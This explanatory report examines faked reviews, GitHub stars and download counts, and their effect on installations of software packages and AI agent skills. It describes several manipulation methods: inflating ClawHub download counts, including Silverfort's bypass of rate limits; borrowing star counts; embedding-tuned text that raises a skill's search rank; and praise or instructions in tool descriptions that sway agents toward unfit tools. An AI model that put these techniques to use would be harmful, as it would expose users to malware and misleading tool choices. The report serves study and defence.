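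Timing and shared reviewers give better clues. Paid reviewers often review the same set of products within a short time, because they take jobs from the same sellers. *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* describes one method that looks for these bursts of reviews and another that starts from known cheats and searches for accounts linked to them. The second method is useful because manipulators individually behave much like other reviewers, but their connections to each other are harder to hide. Amazon seems to have done something similar in its March 2020 purge, when its deletions were concentrated on particular reviewers rather than particular products.

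Sellers adapt to each check. They ask reviewers to wait before posting and to search for the product instead of using a direct link, which could reveal where they came from. They recruit only people in the US who already have a history of reviews. Facebook periodically deletes the groups used for recruiting, but new ones soon appear.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products in the sample, which suggests that it can recognise many fakes. But the deletions took over 100 days on average, with a median of 53 days, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days. The products kept most of their gains in search ranking for at least two months after recruiting stopped.

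Platforms may not want to remove every fake review quickly. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the model by Gandhi and colleagues implies that quietly removing fakes would cost Amazon the most revenue in the short run, because it ends the inflated sales without making shoppers trust the ratings more. The most profitable policy would be to persuade the public that policing is strict while blocking just enough fakes to seem credible.

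### What the law forbids

Buying fake reviews was unlawful in the US well before a specific rule banned it. In February 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, brought a case against a seller of weight-loss supplements that had bought reviews on Amazon. The agency adopted a rule in August 2024 that took effect that October. The rule bans writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews written by AI. It also bans paying for reviews that must be positive or negative, and trading in fake followers or views on social media for commercial purposes. Companies that knowingly break the rule can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

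The FTC's rule works best against companies that the agency can find and fine. Sherry He and colleagues matched about 70% of the products they studied to US trademark records, and 84% of those belonged to sellers in China. It is also unclear whether the rule's ban on fake social media metrics would cover stars and download counts in a software registry.

### From kettles to agent tools

App stores and browser-extension stores are closer to agent registries than Amazon is, because people use them to install strangers' code. *Search Rank Fraud and Malware Detection in Google Play* (Rahman et al., 2017) analysed 87,000 Android apps and 2.9 million reviews, and found that 75% of the malicious apps it identified had also used fraud to climb the search rankings. The detection program relied partly on traces of review fraud, so it may have missed malicious apps that didn't cheat. Still, the result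 suggests that attackers pay for reputation when it brings them victims.

The bigger difference from Amazon is that someone whose extension copies passwords in the background sees no reason to complain. Amazon buyers can tell when a kettle leaks, and one-star reviews from such buyers brought the inflated ratings back down. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) found that users did not give lower ratings to extensions with malware, policy violations or known security flaws. About half of those extensions had no reviews, so ignorance is a more likely explanation than paid praise. Agent tools that work as advertised while they steal, such as `better-polymarket`, have the same problem.

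Many agent registries don't collect written complaints. ClawHub, for example, shows counts but no written reviews. Pleased users can raise a count, but nobody can lower it by reporting a theft. Counts also give investigators less evidence than written reviews would. Stars come from accounts, so a registry can look for groups of accounts that star the same skills at about the same time, but downloads may not come from an identifiable person.

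Faking is also cheaper for free tools. A fake Amazon review costs the seller a real product plus taxes and fees, about $19 even for the worse product in the example above. A free skill has no purchase to verify and no stock to give away, and sellers of GitHub stars don't have to write anything. Free tools also lack the price competition that softened the effect of mistrust in the Amazon simulations, so if users stop believing the counts, an honest newcomer can't win them over with a discount.

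Slow removal of fake reviews also does more harm with agent tools than with ordinary products. When Amazon deletes a fake review after 53 days, shoppers who bought a poor humidifier in the meantime can return it. A malicious skill can copy a user's passwords the first time it runs, so removing its fake stars two months later doesn't help users who have already run it.

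## Do faked stars and download counts get software and agent tools installed?

Stars and download counts cost little to fake, but faking them helps an attacker only if it leads people to install something they otherwise wouldn't. Two randomised experiments with Python programmers found no sign of this, while three demonstrations with agent skills seemed to show it.

### The trade in GitHub stars

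GitHub users star a repository (a project's folder of code, with its history) to bookmark it or show approval. Many skills are hosted in GitHub repositories and take their star counts from them. Merchants sell stars on their own websites, through messaging apps and on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, usually in batches of 50 or 100. Members of exchanges star each other's projects, and at least one company has offered gifts for stars. GitHub's rules prohibit selling stars, trading them and rewarding people for them.

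In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, Hao He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) measured the trade in fake stars with a program they wrote called StarScout. (Hao He is not the Sherry He of the Amazon studies.) They ran it on the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which contains 326 million stars.

StarScout looks for throwaway accounts, which star one repository, do at most one other thing there on the same day, and never appear again. Real people sometimes do this too, so the program counts such stars only where a repository has at least 50 of them, the smallest batch that merchants often sell. It also looks for accounts that act in lockstep, flagging groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository received 25 or more stars from the group within 30 days. A merchant who promises quick delivery and reuses the same accounts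 can hardly avoid producing this pattern.

StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars, 4.93 million of them for lockstep behaviour. Some were on very popular projects whose owners had probably done nothing wrong, because fake accounts seem to star such projects as camouflage. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where suspect stars exceeded a tenth of the lifetime total and where, in at least one month, more than 50 suspect stars arrived and outnumbered the real ones. That left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

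Nobody outside GitHub can prove that a particular star is fake, so the team tested StarScout indirectly. Other investigators had already exposed a malware campaign with 847 starred repositories, and StarScout found 81% of those repositories and 76% of the accounts behind them. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories with suspected campaigns and 57% of the accounts had disappeared from GitHub, compared with only 5% of repositories and 4% of accounts in random samples of starred repositories and the accounts that starred them. This strongly supports the list of repositories and more weakly supports the list of accounts. GitHub may also remove malware more readily than the accounts that promoted it.

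Suspected fake stars never exceeded about 1% of all stars in a month, but they were concentrated on a small number of projects. At the peak, in July 2024, StarScout linked suspected fake-star campaigns to 3,499 repositories, or 16.66% of those that received at least 50 stars that month.

Most of the deleted repositories had names advertising pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats. Their contents are gone, so He and colleagues infer from the names and from similar surviving repositories that most of them spread malware. One repository they caught while it was still online claimed to be a blockchain application but contained code that stole cryptocurrency. At least 109 of its 111 stars were suspect. In a random sample of the surviving repositories, 31% were spam or phishing and 15% were AI projects, many of them from academics or start-ups.

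The team also estimated whether fake stars attract real ones by comparing each repository's totals from month to month. They estimated that a repository that doubles the real stars it gains in one month gains about 29% more real stars the next month. Doubling the fake stars goes with only about 5% more real stars the next month and 2% more the month after. Repositories with twice as many fake stars from more than two months earlier gained about 3% fewer real ones. These are correlations and may have other explanations. For example, a careless maintainer might both buy stars and neglect the project.

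A benefit that fades within two months is enough for someone spreading malware, since 84% of the repositories with suspected campaigns were active for less than ten days. It may disappoint a start-up hoping to impress investors.

Stars also don't show that software was installed. Only 229 of the 18,617 repositories had published packages in a registry such as npm or PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Those repositories had 738 packages, with a median of 380 stars, and 70% had no other package in the registry that depended on them, though this measure misses private use. Socket, a security company that employs one of the paper's authors, added StarScout's results to its product, which then raised warnings for 283 of its customers' two million software inventories, so a few of these packages had reached commercial software.

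### Borrowing somebody else's repository

A publisher can also get a high star count without buying any stars. The website Libraries.io tracks open-source packages and scores each one with SourceRank, the sum of 18 metrics such as the number of contributors and how recent the last release is. Some metrics come from the code repository that the publisher links to, and Libraries.io doesn't check that the link is genuine.

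Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues (2025) found in *SourceBroken* that a malicious package can inflate five of the 18 metrics by falsely linking to a famous project: basic information, the presence of a source repository, the presence of a README file, stars and contributors. Most of the other metrics are also easy to satisfy, for example by publishing several versions or numbering a release 1.0.0. The hardest to fake are the package's age and the number of other packages that depend on it, because an attacker has to wait six months or create the dependent packages.

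The team collected about 48,700 packages uploaded to PyPI in late 2024, 210 of them malicious, and looked for the SourceRank cut-off that best separated the malicious packages from the rest. They judged each cut-off by its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged packages that are malicious with the share of malicious packages that get flagged. The best cut-off scored 14.87% out of a possible 100%.

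On an older research dataset, the best cut-off had scored 94.5%. But Libraries.io had taken five points off the malicious packages in that dataset, as it does for any package it has recorded as removed from a registry. This deduction doesn't help someone choosing among packages that are still available. Five months after the newer collection ended, Libraries.io had still marked only 6 of its 210 malicious packages as removed.

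The F1 score is low partly because malware is rare. A test that caught 80% of malicious packages and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others would flag 168 malicious packages and about 2,400 harmless ones in this dataset, for an F1 score of 12%. SourceRank can therefore still be informative with a score of 14.87%, and harmless packages did average 7.75 points against 3.46 for malicious ones. But anyone who used it to screen packages would have to reject many harmless ones or let most of the malware through.

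Fifteen of the malicious packages, about 7%, linked to a repository that wasn't theirs. They averaged 10 points, more than the typical harmless package. Three linked to a template project with more than 5,000 stars, run by PyPI's maintainers. The share was 4.2% in the older dataset, and Montaruli and colleagues see this as a growing technique, but fifteen packages are too few to establish a trend.

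### Two experiments with Python packages

Many people fake star and download counts, but that doesn't show that the fakes persuade anyone. In 2023, Shen and Sood ran two randomised experiments to test whether they do (*Social Proof is in the Pudding*, 2026).

The first experiment used 622 new Python packages that appeared on PyPI in the last week of April and had public GitHub repositories. The researchers chose new packages because star counts should matter most when users have little other information. They picked 100 at random and asked people they knew to star them. For 25 of those 100, they also bought 50 stars each from an online shop, which delivered them over several days, probably to avoid GitHub's detection systems. The accounts that gave the bought stars were all created around 20 April, about three weeks before the purchase.

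The median package in the untreated group had no stars. The packages that received stars only from acquaintances gained a median of 19 more than the untreated group, and those that also received bought stars gained 69 more. Shen and Sood counted downloads from PyPI, leaving out known bots, and found no significant difference between the groups after one month or at four later checks. The extra stars also didn't bring more real stars, contributions or reports of problems.

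The second experiment used a random sample of PyPI packages with at least five downloads by people, with 4,814 assigned to treatment and 19,102 to a comparison group. In early June, a script downloaded each treated package 100 times, which raised the median download count from about 20 to about 100. Afterwards, the treated packages gained about 0.2 fewer downloads a day at the median than the comparison group.

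Shen and Sood kept the doses small because they were changing real listings without the consent of the package owners or users, and this limits what the experiments can show. Only 25 packages received the larger dose of stars. In the download experiment, a few very popular packages made the averages so erratic that the researchers could reliably detect an average increase only if it was about 86,000 downloads per package (83% of the mean) or more. Comparing medians is much more sensitive and rules out all but a very small effect on the typical package.

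### Three demonstrations with skills

The evidence that faked numbers get tools installed comes from security researchers who published test skills and counted the users affected. The first was Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln. In January 2026, he added a skill called "What Would Elon Do" to ClawHub. The skill was advertised as helping people make decisions like Elon Musk. When it ran, it displayed a message telling users that he had harmlessly hacked them, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

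At the time, ClawHub didn't check for repeat downloads by the same person. O'Reilly told The Stack that he used a script to push his skill's download count past 4,000, and the skill rose to the top of the download chart. Within eight hours, 16 developers in seven countries had downloaded it, according to Paubox's *Malicious crypto skills compromise OpenClaw AI assistant users*. O'Reilly then ended the experiment.

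MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes the demonstration as "achieving 4,000+ downloads within a single hour". Those downloads were false, and there were about 250 of them for every real one.

By March 2026, ClawHub limited how quickly a user could send download requests and ignored repeats within the same hour. The security company Silverfort bypassed both checks through a function that was meant only for ClawHub's own servers but accepted requests from anyone. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how the company published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, then added more than 20,000 false downloads. Within minutes, the skill ranked first in its category. Over six days, it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies, and each time sent the user's name and the computer's network name to Silverfort.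 Silverfort's own OpenClaw agent also picked the skill when asked to find one for email and calendar tasks. The company reported the flaw on 16 March, and ClawHub's developers fixed it within a day.

The 3,900 figure counts executions, and people may use an email and calendar skill many times a day. If each installed copy ran five times a day, 130 copies would account for the total. Silverfort sells identity security and offers a free plugin that scans skills, so it benefits from an alarming number, though its quick report to ClawHub led to a repair. Other marketplaces may have a similar weakness. According to FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues*, Orca Security, another security firm, found that on one marketplace for coding-agent skills, anyone could raise install counts without logging in.

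The security firm AIR reported a third demonstration in June 2026, which didn't rely on a flaw in a counter. It described a skill named `brand-landingpage`, which claimed to build web pages with a Google design tool. AIR proposed adding the skill to a GitHub repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The owner accepted it after a few days, and the skill then shared the repository's star count. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. According to The Hacker News, AIR said the skill reached about 26,000 agents, which it counted by having each agent send back its user's email address. The skill was harmless when the reviewers and scanners passed it, and AIR later changed the web page it relied on.

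Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked AIR's account against GitHub and found the proposal, the review and the skill itself, which was still in the repository in September. So the borrowed stars are well documented, but the 26,000 figure rests on AIR's own count. The Hacker News notes that AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace and promoted it at the end of its report.

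### Why the results differ

| Test | What the testers changed | Result | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Sood, stars | About 19 or 69 extra stars at the median | No detectable effect on downloads | 522 packages |
| Shen and Sood, downloads | 100 extra downloads | No detectable effect on later downloads | 19,102 packages |
| O'Reilly | Count above 4,000, top of the chart | 16 downloads in eight hours | None |
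| Silverfort | More than 20,000 extra downloads, first in category | About 3,900 executions in six days | None |
| AIR | Borrowed about 36,000 stars and bought advertising | About 26,000 agents, by its own count | None |

The most obvious difference is scale. Fifty bought stars are few beside 20,000 downloads, and Shen and Sood say they can't rule out an effect from campaigns as large as commercial ones. But they also cite field experiments on Kickstarter, Wikipedia and two other sites in which a few early endorsements made later success more likely. Packages linked to suspected star campaigns had a median of 380 stars, several times the largest number bought for any package in the experiment, yet most had no other package depending on them. This doesn't prove that large campaigns fail, because people may buy stars mainly for packages that nobody wants.

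Position in search results probably matters more than the count itself. ClawHub ranked skills with more downloads higher, so people looking for an Outlook skill would have come across Silverfort's first, even if they ignored its download count. On Amazon, products with purchased reviews kept most of their gains in search ranking for months. Shen and Sood deliberately added too few stars to put a package on GitHub's Trending page, which lists projects that are attracting attention, so their stars could work only as a number people saw after finding the repository.

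In the download experiment, many people would not have seen the inflated count. PyPI sends its download logs to a public database, so developers would have had to check that database, or a website or badge that uses it. ClawHub, by contrast, shows the count in its search results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a higher download count doesn't by itself lead to more downloads, but weak evidence about what people do when a registry shows them a large number.

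GitHub's Trending page also seems harder to manipulate than ClawHub's ranking was. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with suspected star campaigns reached it, although the archive He and colleagues searched covers just five programming languages. None of the tests in the table separates the effect of rank from the effect of the count itself. An experiment could separate them by showing people the same skills in the same order with different counts. If rank accounts for most of the effect, hiding the counts from users would achieve little as long as the search engine still used them to rank results.

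Shen and Sood's explanation is that a programmer who builds a package into a product will suffer if it breaks, and so has a reason to look at the documentation, recent changes and how the maintainers respond to problems. Many programmers also know that stars are for sale. Shen and Sood cite an earlier experiment in which false upvotes on a news site raised the later ratings of posts in general but not of posts about information technology.

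The people who installed AIR's skill may well have been less careful, because the firm aimed its advertisement at people outside software. But O'Reilly's 16 victims were developers. The kind of decision may matter more than who makes it. Installing a skill takes one command, and a programmer who would study a component for an employer's product may not bother to do the same for a joke skill about Elon Musk.

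Advertising makes the AIR test especially hard to interpret. Someone who came from Instagram may have installed `brand-landingpage` without seeing the 36,000 stars. Timing also helped O'Reilly, because OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, had just become famous and many new users were looking for things to add to it.

All three demonstrations also lack a control group. Some people would have installed an Outlook skill with an honest count of zero, but nobody knows how many. A better test would use matched pairs, as the postcard experiment on eBay did. Shen and Sood suggest pairs of harmless packages that do the same job under different names, one with a high count and the other with a low count. Security firms are also more likely to publish demonstrations that work than ones that attract no installs.

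Reports of real attacks don't fill this gap. The security firm JFrog reports in *Anatomy of a Deception* that it found a malicious skill on ClawHub, `omnicogg`, whose counter showed over 5,000 downloads in less than three weeks. O'Reilly and Silverfort inflated the same kind of counter, so some or all of those downloads could be fake.

The experiments and the demonstrations conflict less than they appear to. If false downloads had brought 16 real ones to every treated package, as O'Reilly's may have done for his skill, the download experiment would have detected it. But it could easily have missed an effect that brought many installations to a few packages and none to the rest. Such an effect would be enough for an attacker who uploads many copies, as the ClawHavoc group did. Shen and Sood similarly argue that a single organisation adopting malicious software could be serious, and that no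 feasible experiment would detect it.

A small fake count alone probably does little to sway programmers choosing a package. A count large enough to rank first in a registry's search probably does bring installations. The best evidence is the Silverfort test, because its skill climbed the rankings without any reported advertising. It is still unknown how many of the skill's installations the false count caused.

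### Are popular skills safer?

Choosing popular skills could still be sensible if they were safer on average, despite some faking. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited the 2,500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub as of 16 March 2026. The system uses language models to check each skill for malicious code and risky dependencies, and to compare its documentation with what its code does. It also looks for dangerous combinations of skills, such as one that handles passwords and another that sends data to outside servers.

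SkillProbe approved 9.9% of the skills with no findings and 59.8% with minor findings. It rated the other 30.4% "conditional", meaning a person should review their problems. These groups make up the whole sample, so no skill received the worst rating, "rejected", which is for critical vulnerabilities or severe conflicts between documentation and code. Guo and colleagues count the skills approved with minor findings as failures when they conclude that over 90% of popular skills failed a rigorous audit.

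The researchers then sorted the skills by downloads into 25 equal-sized groups. The conditional share stayed between about 20% and 35%, with no clear improvement as downloads rose. Within this sample, then, users could not tell from a skill's download rank whether SkillProbe would find a problem.

Guo and colleagues also say that popular skills carry risks comparable to those of obscure ones, which goes further than their data. ClawHub had passed 10,700 skills a month earlier, so they audited less than a quarter of the registry and none of its least-used skills. Risk could differ greatly between a skill with thousands of downloads and one with five, even if it doesn't between ranks 100 and 2,000.

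The ratings also depend on which language model does the auditing. When the team had eight models audit the 20 most-downloaded skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated nine of them conditional, while GPT-5.2-Codex rated only one that way. All eight rated `nano-banana-pro` conditional. For the audit of 2,500 skills, the team used Nex-N1, which had rated two of the 20 conditional. A stricter model would probably have flagged more than 30%, but the pattern across download ranks might not have changed.

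The download ranks were also open to manipulation. Guo and colleagues' list dates from the day Silverfort reported the flaw it had found, when anyone who knew about it could still raise any skill's count. Attackers who used it would have pushed their own skills into the top 2,500, making popular skills look worse than they would with honest counts.

SkillProbe's results differ from those of Pandey and colleagues, who found fewer signs of malice in ClawHub skills with more downloads. They scanned skills in July and August, months after ClawHub fixed the vulnerability that Silverfort had found, although download counts inflated before then may have survived. More importantly, they looked for malicious intent, whereas many of SkillProbe's findings concern careless documentation or undeclared access, which also occur in honest publishers' skills. Popular skills on ClawHub may be somewhat less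 likely than others to steal from their users, but just as likely to contain careless mistakes.

Even the first of these advantages depends on the ranking being accurate when someone uses it. In mid-March, a user who searched ClawHub for an email and calendar skill and chose the most-downloaded one could have ended up with Silverfort's.

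## Do AI agents judge these signals better than people do?

In most experiments so far, AI agents reacted to ratings, popularity and praise more strongly than people do, even though agents can read a tool's documentation in seconds. The programmers in the two PyPI experiments, by contrast, seemed to ignore a few dozen bought stars. Agents also usually choose from a list that a search engine has already ranked, so a false count can influence the choice before the model reads anything.

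### From a download count to a search rank

Saha, Kazem Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, imitated ClawHub's search with a formula that scores each skill *s* for a query *q*:

S(s, q) = S_lex(s, q) + S_vec(s, q) + 0.08 · log(1 + downloads)

The first term measures how well the listing's words match the query's. The second measures how close the two are in meaning. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The third term increases with popularity.

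In a random sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills, the average skill had 579 downloads. If its publisher adds 20,000 fake downloads, the popularity term grows by 0.08 × log(20,580 / 580), which is 0.29 with natural logarithms and 0.12 with base-10 logarithms. Saha and colleagues don't give the base, but it is probably the natural logarithm, because ClawHub's search code is in TypeScript, whose standard logarithm function is the natural one.

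| Downloads before | False downloads added | Gain in score, natural log | Gain in score, base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 20,000 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 579 | 20,000 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 41,665 (the most-downloaded email skill in the study) | 20,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With either logarithm base, 100 fake downloads help a new skill more than 20,000 help an average one. The logarithm makes it harder for well-established skills to overtake each other with fake downloads, but it gives the first few fakes the largest effect. A registry that blocks sudden floods of downloads but misses a slow trickle would still let a new skill gain a lot.

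How much false downloads change a skill's rank depends on how close the competing skills are in the formula's other two terms. Zhang, who publishes video-editing skills on ClawHub, reports in *ClawHub Just Changed Its Search Algorithm* that the top-ranked skill for "video editing" scored about 3.2, while Zhang's skills with the search words only in their descriptions scored between 1.7 and 1.9. If the formula uses the same scale, a new skill would need more than ten million downloads to close that gap through popularity alone. False downloads therefore matter most among skills that match a query about equally well. Zhang also reports that ClawHub changed its search in March 2026 to look first for a skill whose name exactly matches the query, so the live formula may differ from the one in the study.

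An agent can accept the resulting score without question, as Silverfort's agent did when it recommended the company's inflated skill because it had the highest score. Some skills tell the agent to do this. ClawHub's scanner flagged a skill for finding and installing other skills because it based its risk labels only on download counts. The skill rated anything with more than 1,000 downloads as low-risk and labelled it "Trusted". An agent using it would present a false download count to its user as a security finding.

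### Wording that raises a skill's rank

A publisher can also raise a skill's score without changing the counter. Saha and colleagues copied the top 20 ClawHub skills in each of five categories, such as email and travel, and added a short passage to each copy's `SKILL.md`, about 1% of the file's length. A program built the passage piece by piece, keeping whatever moved the file's list of numbers closer to the search term's. The passages look like strings of loosely related words and don't change what the skill does.

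The altered copy outscored the original 86% of the time. When the researchers ranked each copy against the top 20 skills in its category, it reached the top ten in 80% of cases, compared with about half for a skill placed at random. Passages tuned to a different embedding model reached the top ten in only 50% to 62% of cases, so the trick works much better for an attacker who can test wording against the registry's own model.

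Popularity limited the effect but didn't remove it. With the average 579 downloads and the full formula, the altered copies won 74% of comparisons. In a test on the 50 newest skills on ClawHub, copies with no downloads won 94% of the time at launch but only 40% an hour later, after the new skills had had time to collect downloads. This fits the table above, because even ten downloads are worth 0.19 with natural logarithms.

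### Praise in the description

After the search returns its results, the agent has to pick one. Saha and colleagues tested this step by adding one sentence to a skill's description. The sentence was an exaggeration of what the skill could do, an instruction to use it, or a claim that it was actively maintained or trustworthy. The agent then chose between the original and the altered version for a task that suited both. Across four models, with 2,000 trials each, agents picked the altered version 77.6% of the time. Every model picked it more often than chance, and the exaggerations and instructions worked best.

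The two skills did the same job, so an agent lost nothing by picking the one with the boast. The experiment shows that wording can determine which of two equivalent skills an agent picks, but not whether praise can lead it to pick a worse tool.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested both questions, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to call one of two tools for a request such as a weather forecast. The tools' descriptions differed in one respect at a time, and the models saw each pair in both orders. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the share of trials in which the model picked the tool.

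| What changed | Example | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Social proof | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
| Promised outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | | +44 | +43 |
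| Checkable fact | "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |
| First place in the list instead of second | Identical descriptions | +72 | +72 |

The social-proof result is the most relevant to faked popularity. A publisher who wants to look popular to an agent may not need to buy downloads, because it can write "popular" in the description for free. A thief can add praise just as easily as an honest publisher, so in Spence's terms praise can't separate them. Wang points out that every publisher gains by adding praise, whatever the others do, but that nobody gains once they all have it.

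Praise sometimes led the models to pick a tool that couldn't do the job. When the praised tool had a numerical limit that was too low, such as a maximum file size of 5 MB for a 300 MB file, praise raised how often nano picked it from 16% to 51%, and how often mini did from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever picked a tool that didn't cover the necessary region or language, such as a US-only weather service for a question about Nairobi. Praise also had almost no effect when the tool required access to the user's location and contacts. This is only partly reassuring, because the models were explicitly told in the request that the task needed no personal data, and malware seldom discloses what data it takes.

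Wang repeated the test on three kinds of task that the original analysis had not covered, and the full set of praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect on these tasks, but the test could detect only effects of about 16 to 26 points or more, so it could easily have missed an effect from social proof. Wang's results are provisional until independent raters finish checking that the praise contains no factual claims.

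An earlier experiment by Wang, without a plan fixed in advance, compared more models. All of them picked a tool described in sales copy more often than one described neutrally. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the weakest preference, picking the sales copy 68% of the time, compared with 95% for DeepSeek-V3, and no single kind of praise affected its choices much. It was also the only model that favoured the second tool in the list. When Wang put one heavily advertised tool among five, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked it in every trial. Claude picked it in 47% of trials, more than double the 20% expected by chance.

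A "Sponsored" label reduced picks of the advertised tool by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models Wang tested with it. But in *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) found an explicit sponsored label on only 9.3% of 6,499 paid items that public MCP servers returned to agents.

### Ratings and review counts

The most direct comparison of agents and people comes from online shopping. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models shop in a mock store. An agent opened the pages of two similar products and put one in the basket. The researchers used 50 pairs, rated at most 10 points apart on a 100-point scale, and gave the same pairs to 30 people.

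In 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating made the agent 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product. The effect was largest for o4-mini, at 81 points. For people, the difference was 5 points, which could be chance. Two of the three exceptions, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, chose mostly by the order in which the products appeared. In a follow-up with larger gaps in rating, the effect did not grow in proportion, which suggests that the models responded mainly to which rating was higher.

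Agents also reacted to short claims that the researchers added under a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" When the two products had the same rating and price, these claims shifted the choices of 14 models by 10 to 60 points. People took a different version of the test, in which the claims shifted their choices by about 10 points. In that version, some of the newer models shifted only a little more than people did, including GPT-5 at 13 points.

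A strong reaction to ratings can be reasonable. Someone choosing between two similar products with nothing else to go on should take the higher-rated one nearly every time. Thirty people is also a small sample, although Cherep and colleagues cite a field study at the retailer Wayfair in which an extra half-star raised sales by only about 5%. Reacting strongly becomes a problem when the number is false. In the invented registry from earlier, where attackers had bought high download counts for 60% of their tools, an agent that always picked a tool with a high count would have a 9.5% chance of picking malware, compared with 5% for an agent that picked at random. A person who mostly ignored the counts would be closer to the random picker, and so safer than the agent that followed them.

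In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) used a simulated shop called ACES to measure how much each signal affects an agent's choice. Three models each chose one product from a page of eight. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, then estimated the effect of each. The table shows the effects on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The row on review counts follows from their published estimates.

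| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |

All three models gave some weight to ratings and review counts, as most shoppers would, and discounted advertising. ACES had no human participants, so it can't show whether the models' weights are larger than people's. The models gave the most weight to the shop's own badge, except that GPT-4.1 valued an extra tenth of a star about as much. Favoring the badge is reasonable if the shop awards it carefully, since a seller can't buy it from someone who sells fake reviews. But it also means a malicious publisher who obtained a registry's badge could gain more from it than from a better rating.

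Allouah and colleagues repeated the test using a plain text list instead of a web page, which is closer to what an agent gets from a registry's search command. Position and badges still affected the models' choices, and telling the models to ignore position didn't remove the bias. The preferences can also change without warning. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row of products to favouring the top row.

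### When agents follow one another

In a registry that agents use, each installation raises the count that the next agent sees. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues studied this kind of feedback in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026) by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose which unfamiliar songs to download. Some participants could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and their downloads increasingly concentrated on early favourites.

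Hashemi and colleagues replaced the people with agents based on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. One group saw nothing about other agents' choices. Eight parallel groups saw how many recommendations each song had, with the titles in random order. Eight more also saw the counts, but with the most recommended songs listed first. Every group started with no recommendations, so any song that became popular in only one group did so by luck.

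Showing the counts shifted every model's recommendations away from its independent choices. The shift was about nine times as large as among the people in Music Lab when the order was random, and about four times as large when popular songs came first. The tests with fake downloads could not separate the effects of a high count and a high rank. Here, counts shifted the models' recommendations even without a popularity ranking, and adding the ranking made the shift larger in 12 of the 13 models.

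When popular songs were listed first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent group did, for every model. Nobody in this experiment cheated, but the result suggests that a publisher could gain from faking just the first few dozen users. People in Music Lab also followed early leaders, but in 15 of their 16 groups, choices in the second half matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than choices in the first half did. The agents showed no consistent improvement.

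The comparison with people is rough, because Music Lab's participants listened to recordings and chose how many songs to try, while the agents read lyrics and always picked four. Choosing music also differs from judging whether software is safe. The differences between the models are more reliable, since they all did the same task. Models that scored higher on a general capability test followed the crowd less, as did models that reason at length before answering. When popular songs came first, outcomes were slightly less erratic for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for people.

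In the group without counts, most models also picked songs from all parts of the list about equally. Wang found that the first tool in a list had a 72-point advantage, but those tools had identical descriptions, and the advantage disappeared for nano when one tool clearly didn't cover the region or language in the request. Order probably matters most when an agent has no better basis for choosing, which may often be the case in a registry full of near-identical skills.

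### Malware that waits for an agent's search

Attackers have already placed malware where agents look for tools. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign of about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories from about 6,600 accounts. More than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers for products such as Gmail, Databricks and Docker. Island, which sells a secure browser to companies, found them listed more than 600 times in public catalogues such as LobeHub and Glama. Island could not tell whether the attackers had submitted the listings or the catalogues had copied them automatically.

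The attackers copied an established developer's profile under the account name Naveenkm007, which differs from his by one character. They gave another repository, which had only 63 stars, the name of a skills collection with more than 67,000. The installation instructions led to a ZIP file containing SmartLoader, a program that installs other malware. In this campaign, it installed StealC, which steals passwords and the browser sessions that keep people logged in.

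Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories. That total covers the whole campaign, most of which had nothing to do with agents. A download also isn't an infection, and the attackers could have inflated this count too.

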